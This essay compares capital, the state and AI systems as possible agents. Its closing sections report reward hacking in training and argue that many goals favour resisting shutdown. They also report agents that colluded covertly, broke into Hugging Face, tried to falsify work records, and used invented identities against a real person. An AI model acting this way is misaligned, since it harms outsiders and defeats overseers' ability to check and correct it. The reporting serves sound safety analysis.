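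Another dispute concerns workers. *Time, Labor and Social Domination* (1993), Postone's main book, treats the working class as an integral part of capitalism, not as the force that will end it. *Death of the Death of the Subject* criticises him for subsuming the worker in this way. On Postone's account, as Nesbitt explains it, a strike for higher wages helps turn the treadmill, because higher labour costs give the owner another reason to automate. Nesbitt calls the place of class struggle perhaps the most urgent question that Postone left open. Jackson quotes the geographer David Harvey's verdict that Marxists have never properly resolved how the worker can be both an "object for capital" and a "living creative subject". In practice, workers on strike can be both. The owner may well respond with machines, but strikers who win an eight-hour day have changed their own lives in a way that capital's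 tendency didn't require.

### Mau's mute compulsion

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau relies less on Hegel and starts from what keeps people subject to capital. *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (Mau 2021) argues that capital has a kind of power that can't be reduced to violence or ideology. The title phrase is Marx's. Spectre's *Abstract Models, Concrete Frictions* quotes the passage, in which Marx says that after capitalism's violent beginnings, employers need direct force only in exceptional cases because they can rely on the worker's dependence on capital.

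A warehouse packer with no land or savings turns up on Monday because her rent is due and every other employer within reach wants much the same from her. Nobody has to order her to come, because she has no alternative. No guard keeps her there, and she may think the company is a disgrace, so neither violence nor ideology explains why she works. *Michael Heinrich on Mute Compulsion* describes what compels her as a power based on altering the material conditions of social reproduction, which means, roughly, the conditions in which people keep themselves and their families going.

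In his thesis, *Mute Compulsion*, Mau (2019) divides this power into vertical and horizontal forms. The vertical form is the power of capitalists over workers, while the horizontal form works through the market, where firms have to keep up with their competitors. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* examines both forms and finds that Marx presents the conduct of capitalists, too, as strongly conditioned by competition.

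In *The Despotism of Subsumption*, Mau (2023) treats even the boss as a product of this power, calling the capitalist's authority at work "merely the form of appearance of the impersonal power of capital". The word "merely" goes too far, because competition limits what a manager can do but doesn't decide all of it. If a cruel manager replaces a kind one, the packing targets may stay the same because a rival warehouse sets the pace, but a packer's working day may get much worse.

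Economic compulsion also depends on the threat of violence, since it stays "mute" only while somebody else is ready to enforce property. The rent matters because a court can order her eviction, and her lack of land matters because the police will remove her from other people's. This is consistent with Mau, who treats economic power as intertwined with violence and ideology, as Westgard Cruice (2023) points out in a review.

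Mau's account gives capital a direction without making it an agent. The woman and her employer are both under compulsion, and neither has to suppose that anybody is compelling them. This supports the idea of an alien power much better than it supports the claim that capital is an agent. The account can also be tested in practice, because the compulsion should weaken when people get another way to live, such as a secure income that doesn't depend on a job.

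### A relation between people

Other readers of Marx worry that this account gives capital too much independence. They hold that capital is a relation between people and only appears independent, though the appearance has real effects. They rely mainly on Marx's *The Fetishism of Commodities and the Secret Thereof*, which uses the example of a wooden table. Once the table is for sale, it also has a value, and people treat that value as a property of the table, like its weight. Similarly, when a ton of iron regularly exchanges for two ounces of gold, the ratio comes to seem like a fact about metals. Marx thinks it actually reflects how much labour each takes to produce, in a society where producers work separately and meet only through exchange. He calls this way of seeing value the fetishism of commodities and compares it with religion, in which people create gods and then feel they are in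 the gods' hands.

He supports this by looking at other ways of organising work. A medieval serf knew how many days he worked for his lord, and no price was involved. A peasant family that grows its own corn and weaves its own linen divides the work by age, sex and season, and its members sell nothing to each other. The serf's arrangement was plainly oppressive, and the family's may be unpleasant too, but in both cases people can see that they are dealing with other people. If fetishism comes from producing for exchange, it isn't a permanent feature of human life.

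Capital's direction does not vanish when someone explains it, as Pepperell's example of the baker and the price of flour illustrates. Degen accepts this, but adds that value comes from a particular way of dividing up labour and is "ultimately a product of human agency", so the automatic subject is not a "non-human actant" that we could set beside human actors. Owners and workers can't see this human origin clearly because they deal with each other through prices. It is hardest to see with interest. A saver who puts £100 in the bank and later finds £103 never meets anyone whose work produced the £3.

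Degen extends the argument to AI, saying that translation software looks like an independent intelligence as long as we forget the human translators whose work trained it. This is a useful reminder, but a thing's origin doesn't settle what it does now. People wrote every line of a chess program, and it still picks its own moves. Capital could likewise be entirely a human product and still have a direction that no human gave it.

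The political theorist Beverley Best argues in *The Automatic Fetish* (2024) that capital is a relation between people which organises their work by a logic that isn't theirs, according to *Inhuman Intelligence*, Jordan Ecker's review of the book in the Cleveland Review of Books. In her account, the everyday view of capital is partial but not false, and capital couldn't operate without it. A shopkeeper has to think about costs and prices, because if she could see only Marx's "value" she wouldn't know what to charge. Ecker concludes that something like an inhuman intelligence already governs us, and notes that Friedrich Hayek came close to the same view but approved of it, because he thought markets processed information better than any planner could.

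Ecker is too quick to infer an intelligence from an order that nobody designed. He quotes Adam Ferguson, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher, who described institutions that result from human action but not from human design. The path in Hayek's wood also fits that description, and nobody would call it intelligent.

If the workers bought the spinning mill and ran it as a cooperative, they would own the capital and elect the manager, so the relation between owner and worker would be gone. They would still have to compete with other mills to sell yarn, and if a rival halved its costs, they would face Emil's problem. They might share the losses more fairly or accept lower incomes than an investor would, but they couldn't ignore the price. Postone and Mau are therefore right that the pressure doesn't come from the owner's character. Their critics are right that it comes from other people, who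 run the rival mills and buy the cheaper yarn, so the example can be explained without treating capital as a separate being.

### An attempt to write it down

In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Cesare Carissimo and Marcin Korecki take the opposite approach and build capital as an agent from the start. They borrow their tools from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and their model has these parts:

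- An agent observes something and takes an action, and the environment answers with a new observation. The sequence of observations and actions up to any moment is a history.
- The agent is a rule, λ, that takes a history and gives the probability of each possible action. The environment is a rule, e, that takes a history and an action and gives the probability of each possible next observation.
- Capital comes in small indivisible units, like cents. Each unit makes certain observations and actions possible, and some actions create new units.
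- The reward, r, is the number of new units. Accumulated capital is the sum of all rewards so far: G = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ.
- People, companies and countries each control a share of the units. A larger share gives its holder more agency.

For example, a baker can check the price of ovens and use the bakery's money to buy one, which someone with no money couldn't do. The oven lets the bakery do new things, such as bake 200 loaves a day, and the profit on the loaves becomes new units of capital.

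An agent in the model tries to maximise its future rewards, but later rewards count for less. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much less. Suppose the baker can take 10 now or wait a year and get 12. If γ is 0.9, the 12 is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 today, so she waits. If γ is 0.8, it is worth 9.6, so she takes the 10.

Carissimo and Korecki build the goal of accumulation into their model. They define capital as a system embodied in quantified value "and that which pursues its maximization", and their tenth proposition states that the goal of a capital agent is to increase itself by accumulating. They don't prove their propositions, which are conditions that anything must meet to count as an example of the model, and they admit that the definition is self-referential. So one can't use the model as evidence that capital seeks to grow, because that is one of its assumptions.

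The formulas also assume that every reward is zero or a positive whole number of units, so accumulated capital can rise or stand still but can't fall. The text mentions economic crises, in which the system degenerates, but the sum can't represent a bankruptcy. Before the model could be applied to the two owners above, it would have to be changed so that Emil could lose money.

The tenth proposition is about the goal of whoever controls some capital, and it also doesn't follow that capital as a whole pursues the same goal. If two bakeries each spend 10 on advertising to win the other's customers and the advertisements cancel out, their combined capital shrinks by 20, even though each acted sensibly. Carissimo and Korecki suggest that "something akin to a will of its own" arises in capital, because most people want peace and a healthy environment while capital keeps growing through war and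 pollution. But a result that most people don't want, such as a traffic jam, isn't enough to show a will. They also note that capital can grow by improving nature and that trade flourishes more in peacetime.

They do draw some conclusions that aren't built into the definition. One is that "maximising capital" has no well-defined meaning in an open world. New options keep appearing, and some choices permanently rule out others, so even a perfect calculator couldn't be sure of reaching a maximum. Another is that capital counts as artificially intelligent only to the extent that optimisation drives it, because people who control capital also act on values they can't express as quantities, as when a baker refuses to sell to a customer she despises. Even where optimisation does drive capital, they say, we shouldn't read intentions into the prices it produces. This position is more modest than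 the title suggests, and it is compatible with the departure claim.

The example of Dora and Emil explains the drive to accumulate better than Carissimo and Korecki's model does, and it is much simpler. It assumes only that some owners reinvest more than others and that they all earn similar returns, and a growing bias towards accumulation follows. Carissimo and Korecki propose to check their model against past crises and large transfers of wealth. That check would be most informative if it tried to explain the drive to accumulate instead of assuming it.

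### A firm, a market and capital as a whole

We can now apply the previous section's four tests of agency to capital: whether treating it as an agent improves predictions, whether it has a way to reach consistent judgements, whether it adapts when the effects of its actions change, and whether it maintains itself.

| Test | A firm | A market | Capital as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | Yes | Rarely | Little beyond what owners' motives predict |
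| Consistent judgements | Yes, if its board has a procedure | No | No |
| Adapts as a unit | Yes | Prices do, through the traders | Only through its owners |
| Maintains itself | Partly | Partly | Largely, with outside help |

A firm does well on the tests for agency. If we know that a supermarket chain seeks profit, we can predict that it will close a branch that keeps losing money, without knowing who sits on the board. The board can notice and correct decisions that contradict each other, and the chain adapts its prices to its customers.

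A market is much less like an agent. Saying that the market wants cheaper bread adds nothing to saying that bakers undercut one another. Buyers and sellers have to agree on a price, but they don't have to agree on where prices are going. Prices respond quickly to news, but the traders' own reasons already explain why.

Capital as a whole is harder to judge, because "capital seeks to grow" and "owners seek profit" nearly always predict the same behaviour. The predictions differ when total capital can grow only if each owner holds back. Each mill owner gains by cutting wages, but workers are also customers, so if all the owners cut wages, too few people may be able to afford the shirts they make. An agent that aimed to increase total capital would try to prevent this, but individual owners have no reason to. Ecker remarks that slumps look arbitrary to the people who help to cause them. A slump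 of this kind is evidence against treating capital as an agent, unless someone can identify an institution that tried to stop it on capital's behalf.

The result is different for self-maintenance. A single firm buys its next batch of cotton with the proceeds of the last one, but it may fail in any year, and its owner can close it. Capital as a whole survives the failure of particular firms. Marx writes that in the circuit "all premises of the process appear as its result". Sales return the money for another round, and workers who have spent their wages on food and rent need to earn more, so this week's production recreates both the capital and the labour for next week's. The monastery maintained itself in roughly the same way through its novices and its land.

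So the firm is the best candidate for an agent, and capital as a whole is a better candidate for a subject. Postone's word "blind" fits such a subject rather well, because a process can reproduce itself without representing the world or aiming at anything. But capital doesn't produce everything it needs. Parents bring up the next generation of workers, mostly without pay, and the mill uses air and water that no firm made. The mill's owner also depends on the state to enforce contracts and keep other people out of the warehouse.

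## How the state acts, and why its results surprise it

If someone breaks into the mill's warehouse and refuses to leave, a bailiff may remove him. The bailiff has no personal quarrel with the intruder, and the eviction would still stand if the bailiff retired the next day, because everyone involved regards it as an act of the state. But the state cannot physically evict anyone itself, so something has to make the bailiff's act count as the state's.

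### Hobbes's artificial man

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), called the state an "Artificiall Man" and used the idea of authorisation to explain how it acts. If you authorise your sister to sell your car, she signs the papers, but you have sold the car and must hand it over. Hobbes calls her the actor and you the author. Someone can also act for a thing, even though a thing cannot authorise anyone. The overseer of a bridge may order repairs on its behalf because its owners gave him the power to do so. Springborg (2007), in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives*, notes that the chapter on authorisation has no counterpart in the earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory.

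Hobbes uses authorisation to turn a crowd into a single person:

1. Each member promises every other member to accept whatever one ruler, or one assembly, does as his own act, provided that the others do the same.
2. The ruler promises nothing in return, so no subject can accuse him of breaking the agreement.
3. Whatever the ruler does in that role now counts as the act of all of them.
4. When he dies, a successor takes over the role, along with its debts and treaties.

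Suppose a king borrows £1 million to build a fleet and then dies. The lender can still demand the money, although he has never spoken to the taxpayers who will repay it. In the same way, a shepherd can be at war with people he has never heard of. For Hobbes, the subjects don't have to agree about the loan or the war, because having one representative speak for them makes them one person. If that representative is a single man, this avoids the trouble the café directors had in forming a consistent view. An assembly could contradict itself as they did, and Hobbes preferred a monarch.

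Hardly anybody has made such a promise. Hobbes also counted people who submitted to a conqueror out of fear as having authorised him, which makes authorisation very easy to obtain. We can use his account to work out whose act the eviction is, but not whether the state wants anything. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, points out that Hobbes compared the state to a watch, which moves but doesn't think. Hobbes wanted a machine that would work even with a fool in charge.

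### Does a state want anything?

Scholars of international relations often write that a state fears its neighbour or wants an alliance, but most would say, if asked, that this is shorthand for what individual people do. Wendt's *The state as person in international theory* (2004) argues that such statements are literally true. If they were only a convenient fiction, he says, their success in explaining world politics would be a miracle.

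Wendt gives several reasons why we can't simply replace the state with its members. Saying that the United States is just its citizens presupposes the United States, because it determines who counts as a citizen. The intention to invade Iraq didn't depend much on which officials held it, and a state can keep its identity even after all its members have changed. Nor can any individual wage a war or impose sanctions alone. Wendt calls this inability arguably decisive, but two people can sing a duet that neither could sing alone, and this doesn't require an agent beyond the two of them. The point about changing members is more convincing, because it explains how a foreign diplomat can predict what a state will do without knowing which officials hold which posts.

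For Wendt, a full person has intentions, is an organism and is conscious. He argues that if everything is ultimately physical, a state meets only the first condition. It is at most a superorganism, like a beehive, and it isn't conscious. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, questions whether any state has ever been the perfect corporate agent he describes. Wendt's own example of Somalia supports this doubt. Other governments recognised it as a state when it had no effective control of its territory, so recognition evidently doesn't make a state able to act.

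In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argues that states have interests of their own. Marxists had usually held that the state serves the class that owns the land or the factories. Skocpol defines the state as a set of administrative, police and military organisations under an executive. These organisations need revenue, which they may have to take from the dominant class. They also need order at home, and they may make concessions to the poor to get it, even at the expense of the rich.

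France was one of her cases. In the 1780s the monarchy was close to bankruptcy after helping the American colonies fight Britain. In 1787 the finance minister, Calonne, proposed a land tax that nobles would have to pay like everyone else. An assembly of notables rejected it, and eventually the king had to summon the Estates General, which had not met since 1614 and where the Revolution began. The monarchy's attempt to tax landowners suggests that it was not merely their instrument.

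Mitchell (1991), in *The Limits of the State*, replies that Skocpol changes what she counts as the state as her argument proceeds. It is little more than a warlike king when she explains what it wanted, but it includes provincial assemblies and purchased offices, in which the landed class held much of the local power, when she explains why the king couldn't get the money. This is a fair criticism of where she draws the boundary, but the king and the notables did want different things, so some of the people running the state had interests opposed to the landowners', even if landowners were running part of it too.

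### Looking behind the mask

In 1977 the British Home Secretary deported Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, and gave no reason except the interest of the state. In *Notes on the Difficulty of Studying the State*, written the same year and published after his death, Abrams (1988) wanted to explain how that reason could be enough.

Abrams distinguishes the state-system, the actual institutions of government, from the state-idea, the belief that a single thing with its own interest stands behind them. A sociologist of religion can study churches and theology without deciding whether God exists, and Abrams wants students of politics to treat the state the same way. He finds that the institutions behind the idea are "divided against one another, volatile and confused", and that they agree on a position for a while and then drop it. He calls the state "the unified symbol of an actual disunity",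 a mask that makes one group's power over others look like the common interest.

He does allow one exception, which is that British institutions were united in wanting to maintain a capitalist economy whatever the consequences. He attributes this to economic and other interests outside them. But a goal that outranks all others and survives changes of government is what we would look for in an agent, wherever the goal came from.

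Mitchell agrees that people produce the state's apparent separateness, but he doesn't think that separateness is an illusion. One of his examples is Aramco, the group of American companies with exclusive rights to Saudi oil. After the Second World War, the Saudis demanded that their royalty rise from 12% to 50% of profits. Aramco didn't want to pay the difference, but the State Department wanted the Saudi monarchy to have it. They found a loophole that let Aramco treat the payment as a foreign tax and subtract it from what the company owed the US Treasury. A company that owed the Treasury $50 million and paid the Saudis $50 million would then owe the Treasury nothing, so American taxpayers would unknowingly subsidise the Saudi monarchy.

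It is hard to say where the state ended and the company began, since each was using the other. The line still mattered, because Congress might have refused to give the Saudis the money openly, and the payment attracted less attention while Aramco counted as a private firm. Mitchell concludes that people draw the line within a single network of institutions, and that drawing it gives some of them power. He traces the state's apparent independence to practical things such as barracks, daily drill and chains of command, which made an army seem like a machine separate from the men in it. *Defining the State from Within* looks for the same line-drawing in policymaking, where people fight over what counts as official.

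The British theorist Bob Jessop treats the state as a social relation, much as Marx treated capital. He argues in *State Power* (2007) that particular politicians and officials exercise the state's powers, and that what they can achieve depends on the balance of forces around them. The institutions they work in also make some strategies easier than others, which Jessop calls strategic selectivity. Suppose a council lets people object to a new road only in writing and within three weeks. A golf club with a lawyer will manage this more easily than tenants on short leases, so roads will tend to run past the tenants, whoever is mayor. Strategic selectivity can explain why policy keeps the same bias for decades without anyone having planned it, but it predicts little until somebody has worked out the balance of forces.

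### How war gave taxpayers a say

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that war made the state and the state made war. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he explains how rulers who only wanted to beat other rulers ended up sharing power with their subjects.

A ruler needs money to fight, and other people have it. He can send armed men to take it, but people will hide their goods, move them abroad or revolt, and he has to pay the armed men. Suppose a king seizes 40 and spends 25 on collecting it, which leaves him 15. If merchants and landowners agree to a tax, he might collect 60 and spend only 5, which leaves him 55. Their consent is worth 40 to him, so they can ask for something in return, such as a say in how he spends the money. He has a reason to keep his word, because he will need money again. A parliament can develop from this bargain even if the king never wanted one.

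In England this took four centuries. Edward I went to war with France in 1294 and imposed a duty of 40 shillings on each sack of exported wool. By 1297 he was fighting the Scots as well, and he tried to collect another tax without proper consent. Barons and merchants protested. That autumn, while he was in Flanders, his government issued the Confirmation of the Charters, which gave up the wool duty and promised to take such taxes only with the common assent of the realm.

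Charles I was at war with Spain and France in 1628 and needed money from Parliament. To get it, he accepted the Petition of Right, under which he could not tax people without Parliament's consent. He then ruled for eleven years without calling a parliament, funded partly by a levy called ship money, until a war with the Scots forced him to call one. Civil war followed, and in 1649 Parliament's side beheaded him.

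After the revolution of 1688, William III took England into a long war with France. Parliament granted part of his revenue for only a few years at a time, so he had to keep summoning it, and it has met every year since 1689. In 1694 it authorised the Bank of England, whose investors lent the government £1.2 million at 8%. They could be fairly confident of repayment, because people like themselves sat in Parliament. No king had planned any of this, but it increased the state's revenue, because Parliament voted taxes on a scale that Charles could never have collected.

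The result depends on who has the money and how easily they can withhold it. War led to bargaining in Brandenburg too, but the peasants did not benefit. The towns there were weaker, and many peasants could not leave the land. In 1653 the nobles granted the ruler 530,000 thalers over six years, which helped him keep an army, and in return he confirmed their power over the peasants on their estates.

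Tilly's theory has met several objections. Deborah Boucoyannis, in *Kings as Judges* (2021), argues that English kings could hold regular parliaments because they were already strong enough to make nobles attend, and that people came to seek justice as well as to discuss taxes. Thomas Ertman's *Birth of the Leviathan* (1997) puts more weight on the kind of local government a country had before the pressure of war began. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), Miguel Centeno looks at Latin America, where nineteenth-century wars seldom produced strong states. Governments there paid for the wars largely with foreign loans and customs duties, so they had less need to bargain with their own rich.

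Centeno's evidence limits where Tilly's mechanism applies but arguably supports it, since people got no say where the ruler could get money without asking them for it. Boucoyannis's objection is more serious because, if she is right, the institution that the bargaining was supposed to have created existed before the bargaining began.

### The forest in the ledger

Officials can also get results they didn't want when nobody is bargaining with them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that no official can deal with a society in all its detail, so officials simplify it with surnames, maps and standard measures until they can record it in an office. He calls this making it legible. Trouble starts when they rebuild the society to fit the record. His opening example is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century:

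1. Officials wanted a steady income from timber and firewood. A forest also gave villagers grazing, fruit, medicinal plants and bark for tanning, but these brought in little revenue, so the officials ignored them.
2. Foresters learned to estimate the amount of wood. In one method, assistants walked through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and put the right nail into every trunk. They knew how many nails they had started with, so the ones left over told them how many trees of each size there were.
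3. From such counts the foresters made tables for a standard tree, which gave the timber they could expect at each age.
4. They then changed the forest to match the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted one species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows and all at once.
5. The first crop did very well, because it grew on rich soil that the old mixed forest had built up.
6. Spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so the damage became clear only with the second crop. The soil had grown poorer, storms could flatten whole stands of the same age, and insects that fed on spruce found it everywhere. Scott cites timber losses of 20 to 30%.

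Villagers felt the loss much sooner, but the records covered only timber, not grazing for their goats, so for decades the method appeared to work. Later foresters put up nesting boxes for birds and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what their predecessors had cleared away.

Scott accepts some simplification, such as the list of children that a vaccination programme needs. He expects disaster when officials have great faith in their plan and the power to impose it, and the people it affects are too weak to resist. Tilly's merchants were in a better position than the villagers, because a king who needed their consent had to listen when they told him what his ledger had missed. As Scott acknowledges, large companies simplify in the same way, so the problem isn't limited to states.

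### Runciman's comparison with AI

Runciman thinks that people who worry about building superhuman machines have forgotten that humans have done it before. He describes modern states and corporations as artificial versions of human beings, and says people began building them in the seventeenth century to overcome their own limitations. These states and corporations changed human life so much that he calls the change the First Singularity, after the name some futurists give to the transformation they expect from AI.

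Like an AI system, a state can act without understanding what it is doing. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing why, and a state can fight a war that nobody in it fully understands. So we can't conclude that a state or an AI system has a mind just because of what it achieves.

Runciman also compares states and robots by whether they can be copied. Denmark and South Korea have little else in common, yet both are prosperous modern states, and he infers that there is a blueprint that works regardless of who uses it. He doesn't count ancient Rome as a robot, because political models were very hard to transplant before modern times. Two successes are weak evidence for a blueprint, though, since many former colonies inherited European-style ministries and courts with much worse results. Runciman acknowledges that no two states are identical and that copying one is harder than it looks.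 An AI model, by contrast, can be copied exactly by anyone who has the file.

The comparison between states and AI systems fails partly because a state is made up of people, who can refuse to do their part. Soldiers desert, clerks leak documents, and judges rule against the governments that appointed them. An AI system has no staff who could do this. The comparison also fails because people build AI systems in the hope that they will think better than their makers. In Runciman's reading of Hobbes, the state is stronger than its members but no smarter, and Hobbes thought groups tended to be more stupid than the individuals in them.

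Runciman concludes that people on their own will have relatively little power over the future and will have to choose which artificial agents to side with. This is gloomier than the control claim, but his description of the state gives a reason to doubt his conclusion. If a state consists of people, then voters who get their government to restrain a company are still exercising human control, though they need a large organisation to do it.

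### A state put to the four tests

Treating a state as an agent is most useful for predicting how it deals with outsiders. A bank that lends to Denmark can expect repayment whoever wins the next election and whatever the finance minister thinks. The approach would have been less useful in the Aramco case, where the State Department gave away money that the Treasury was supposed to collect.

States have cabinets, courts and auditors that can find and remove contradictions, as List and Pettit's test requires, but they may take a long time to do so. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, yet the Department of Agriculture went on supporting the price of tobacco until Congress passed a law ending the scheme in 2004.

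A state adapts as a unit when a decision at the top changes what its offices do, as when a parliament votes new taxes after a defeat. How soon it adapts depends on what its officials measure. The German foresters could respond when timber yields fell, but their ledgers contained nothing about the soil.

A state also does much to maintain itself. Taxes pay the soldiers and collectors who make it possible to raise next year's taxes, a circuit like the mill's. The state trains its own officials and has rules for replacing them. But the taxes come from work and private investment that a government mostly doesn't command, and it needs its officials to keep obeying. Wendt, who thinks that states are real persons, accepts that the people who carry out their intentions can always renegotiate them. His example is the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1991 it still had a huge army and thousands of nuclear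 weapons, but the leaders of its republics stopped acting on its behalf, and by the end of December it no longer existed.

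## Whether AI systems have tendencies of their own

Unlike the Soviet Union, an AI system has no officials to lose. If it has a tendency, it must come from how people trained the system and the situation they put it in.

### From a score to a goal

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. They give the model tasks, score its attempts with a program, and adjust the numbers to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries a programming exercise ten times and passes three times, twice by writing a correct program and once by finding the answers in a folder somebody forgot to delete. Training makes both methods more likely because the score depends only on whether the model passed.

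The objective therefore shapes a system's behaviour without fixing its goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training a system on a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. Training could not favour "get the coin" over "go right", because both had earned the same score. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued more broadly in his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever produced it, so a trained system need not be after reward, just as somebody whose parents praised her for tidying up may now tidy for different reasons.

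In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives real examples like the forgotten folder. One agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it. The page had no setting for the time, so the agent explored the computer until it found another way. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind a research model. OpenAI hadn't wanted it, but at that scale it couldn't make sure that every task was solvable by the intended method. It adds that people sometimes want a capable agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable probing from unacceptable probing.

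This is good evidence of a tendency. OpenAI looked for it only after the model had caused trouble, but the training records date from before the trouble, so the tendency isn't just an interpretation people made in hindsight.

### From answering to acting

By itself, a model only turns one text into another. It can act when a surrounding program, called a harness, carries out what it writes. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a computer and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and writes its next command. If a model is booking a train to Vienna and reads that the train is full, it can look for another. The loop can go on for days, until the task is finished or the model has produced as much text as its developers allow.

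A long task gives a model time to fail at the ordinary methods and try others. The harness also affects what a model does. OpenAI later measured how readily its models break into computer systems during a certain test, and found that this can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. The instructions could be described as weakening the tendency or as counteracting one that is still there. The second description is safer for anyone who plans to remove the instructions.

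### The same means for different ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, much as a baker and a painter both benefit from more money and both need to stay alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Getting resources, staying in operation and keeping one's goals unchanged are useful for many different final goals. A robot that fetches coffee can resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. If this is right, AI systems share some tendencies whatever goals their training gave them.

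Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simple example is a robot at a fork. If it turns left, somebody switches it off for good. If it turns right, it can choose one of three rooms and stay there. A goal assigns a score to each of the four endings, and a robot that plans perfectly and doesn't mind waiting will head for the ending with the highest score.

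There are 24 ways to assign any four different scores, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the endings. In 6 of these, being switched off gets the highest score, so the robot turns left. In the other 18, it turns right. Three quarters of these goals therefore lead the robot to avoid being switched off, though none is about survival.

The general theorem applies when one option leaves open equivalents of all the outcomes the other does, and possibly more. However the outcomes are scored, at least half of the possible rearrangements of those scores favour the option that leaves more open. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result reachable from it, averaged over many goals. If each score is a random number between 0 and 1, the off switch is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the three rooms is worth 0.75.

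No real system plans perfectly. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly addressed this problem in 2022 by showing that a much weaker condition is enough, roughly that the system would pursue different outcomes if given a different goal. The way the theorem counts goals is harder to defend, because it treats every rearrangement of a goal alike, and developers don't choose goals at random. If they can reliably train a robot to accept being switched off, it hardly matters that most conceivable robots wouldn't. The goals in the theorem are also about where the robot ends up, whereas a robot whose goal is to do as it is told gains nothing by keeping three rooms open.

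J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) tests Bostrom's list with decision theory. Even for randomly chosen desires, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on the list, which include gathering resources, and concludes that the argument supports Bostrom's fears only weakly. According to both the theorem and its critics, the answer depends on which goals systems actually have, so we have to look at what they do.

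### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models were capable of, and it intended the agents to have no access to one another or to the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

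Three outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research then examined what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

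The impossible tasks prompted much of the discussion among the agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

The agents' aim in attacking Hugging Face is less clear. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test, and believed a scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. So some tried to falsify the record or replace the program with an easier one, and others looked for information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly a search for such information. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest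 hour, 97 gave this as a reason, and it was the main reason for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the theft of solutions.

OpenAI had not set up the scorer the agents feared, and they could have submitted the text on the first day and passed. Somebody who knew only how the scoring really worked would have predicted that they would do so. To predict what they did instead, one has to take Dennett's intentional stance and attribute a false belief to them. The agents also meet the stricter unity condition that the thermostat failed. Forging a record, swapping a program and breaking into another company have nothing in common except that each would help an agent that wants to pass and thinks a strict scorer is checking its work.

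Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

These findings have weak points. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which covered little more than a week of activity that had been going on since May, and the investigators spent only six days on its premises. They had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the result "very credulous" because the AI often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was studying. The figures for motives come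 from this kind of analysis, so they are only rough. The reasons a model writes down may also differ from the actual causes of its behaviour. But the evidence that the attack happened doesn't depend on interpreting motives, since Hugging Face had noticed it from the receiving end.

### Ten runs out of 122

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience on a much smaller scale. It gave agents a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, and in 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

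In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to try to get a stranger to accept malicious code, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. The software's maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute said it had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour on a real person without being specifically instructed to.

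The institute also looked for causes in its own set-up. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had switched off some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do there. This is a fair excuse for visiting the wrong website but a poor one for inventing people, since hardly anyone would think to tell an employee testing locks not to do that.

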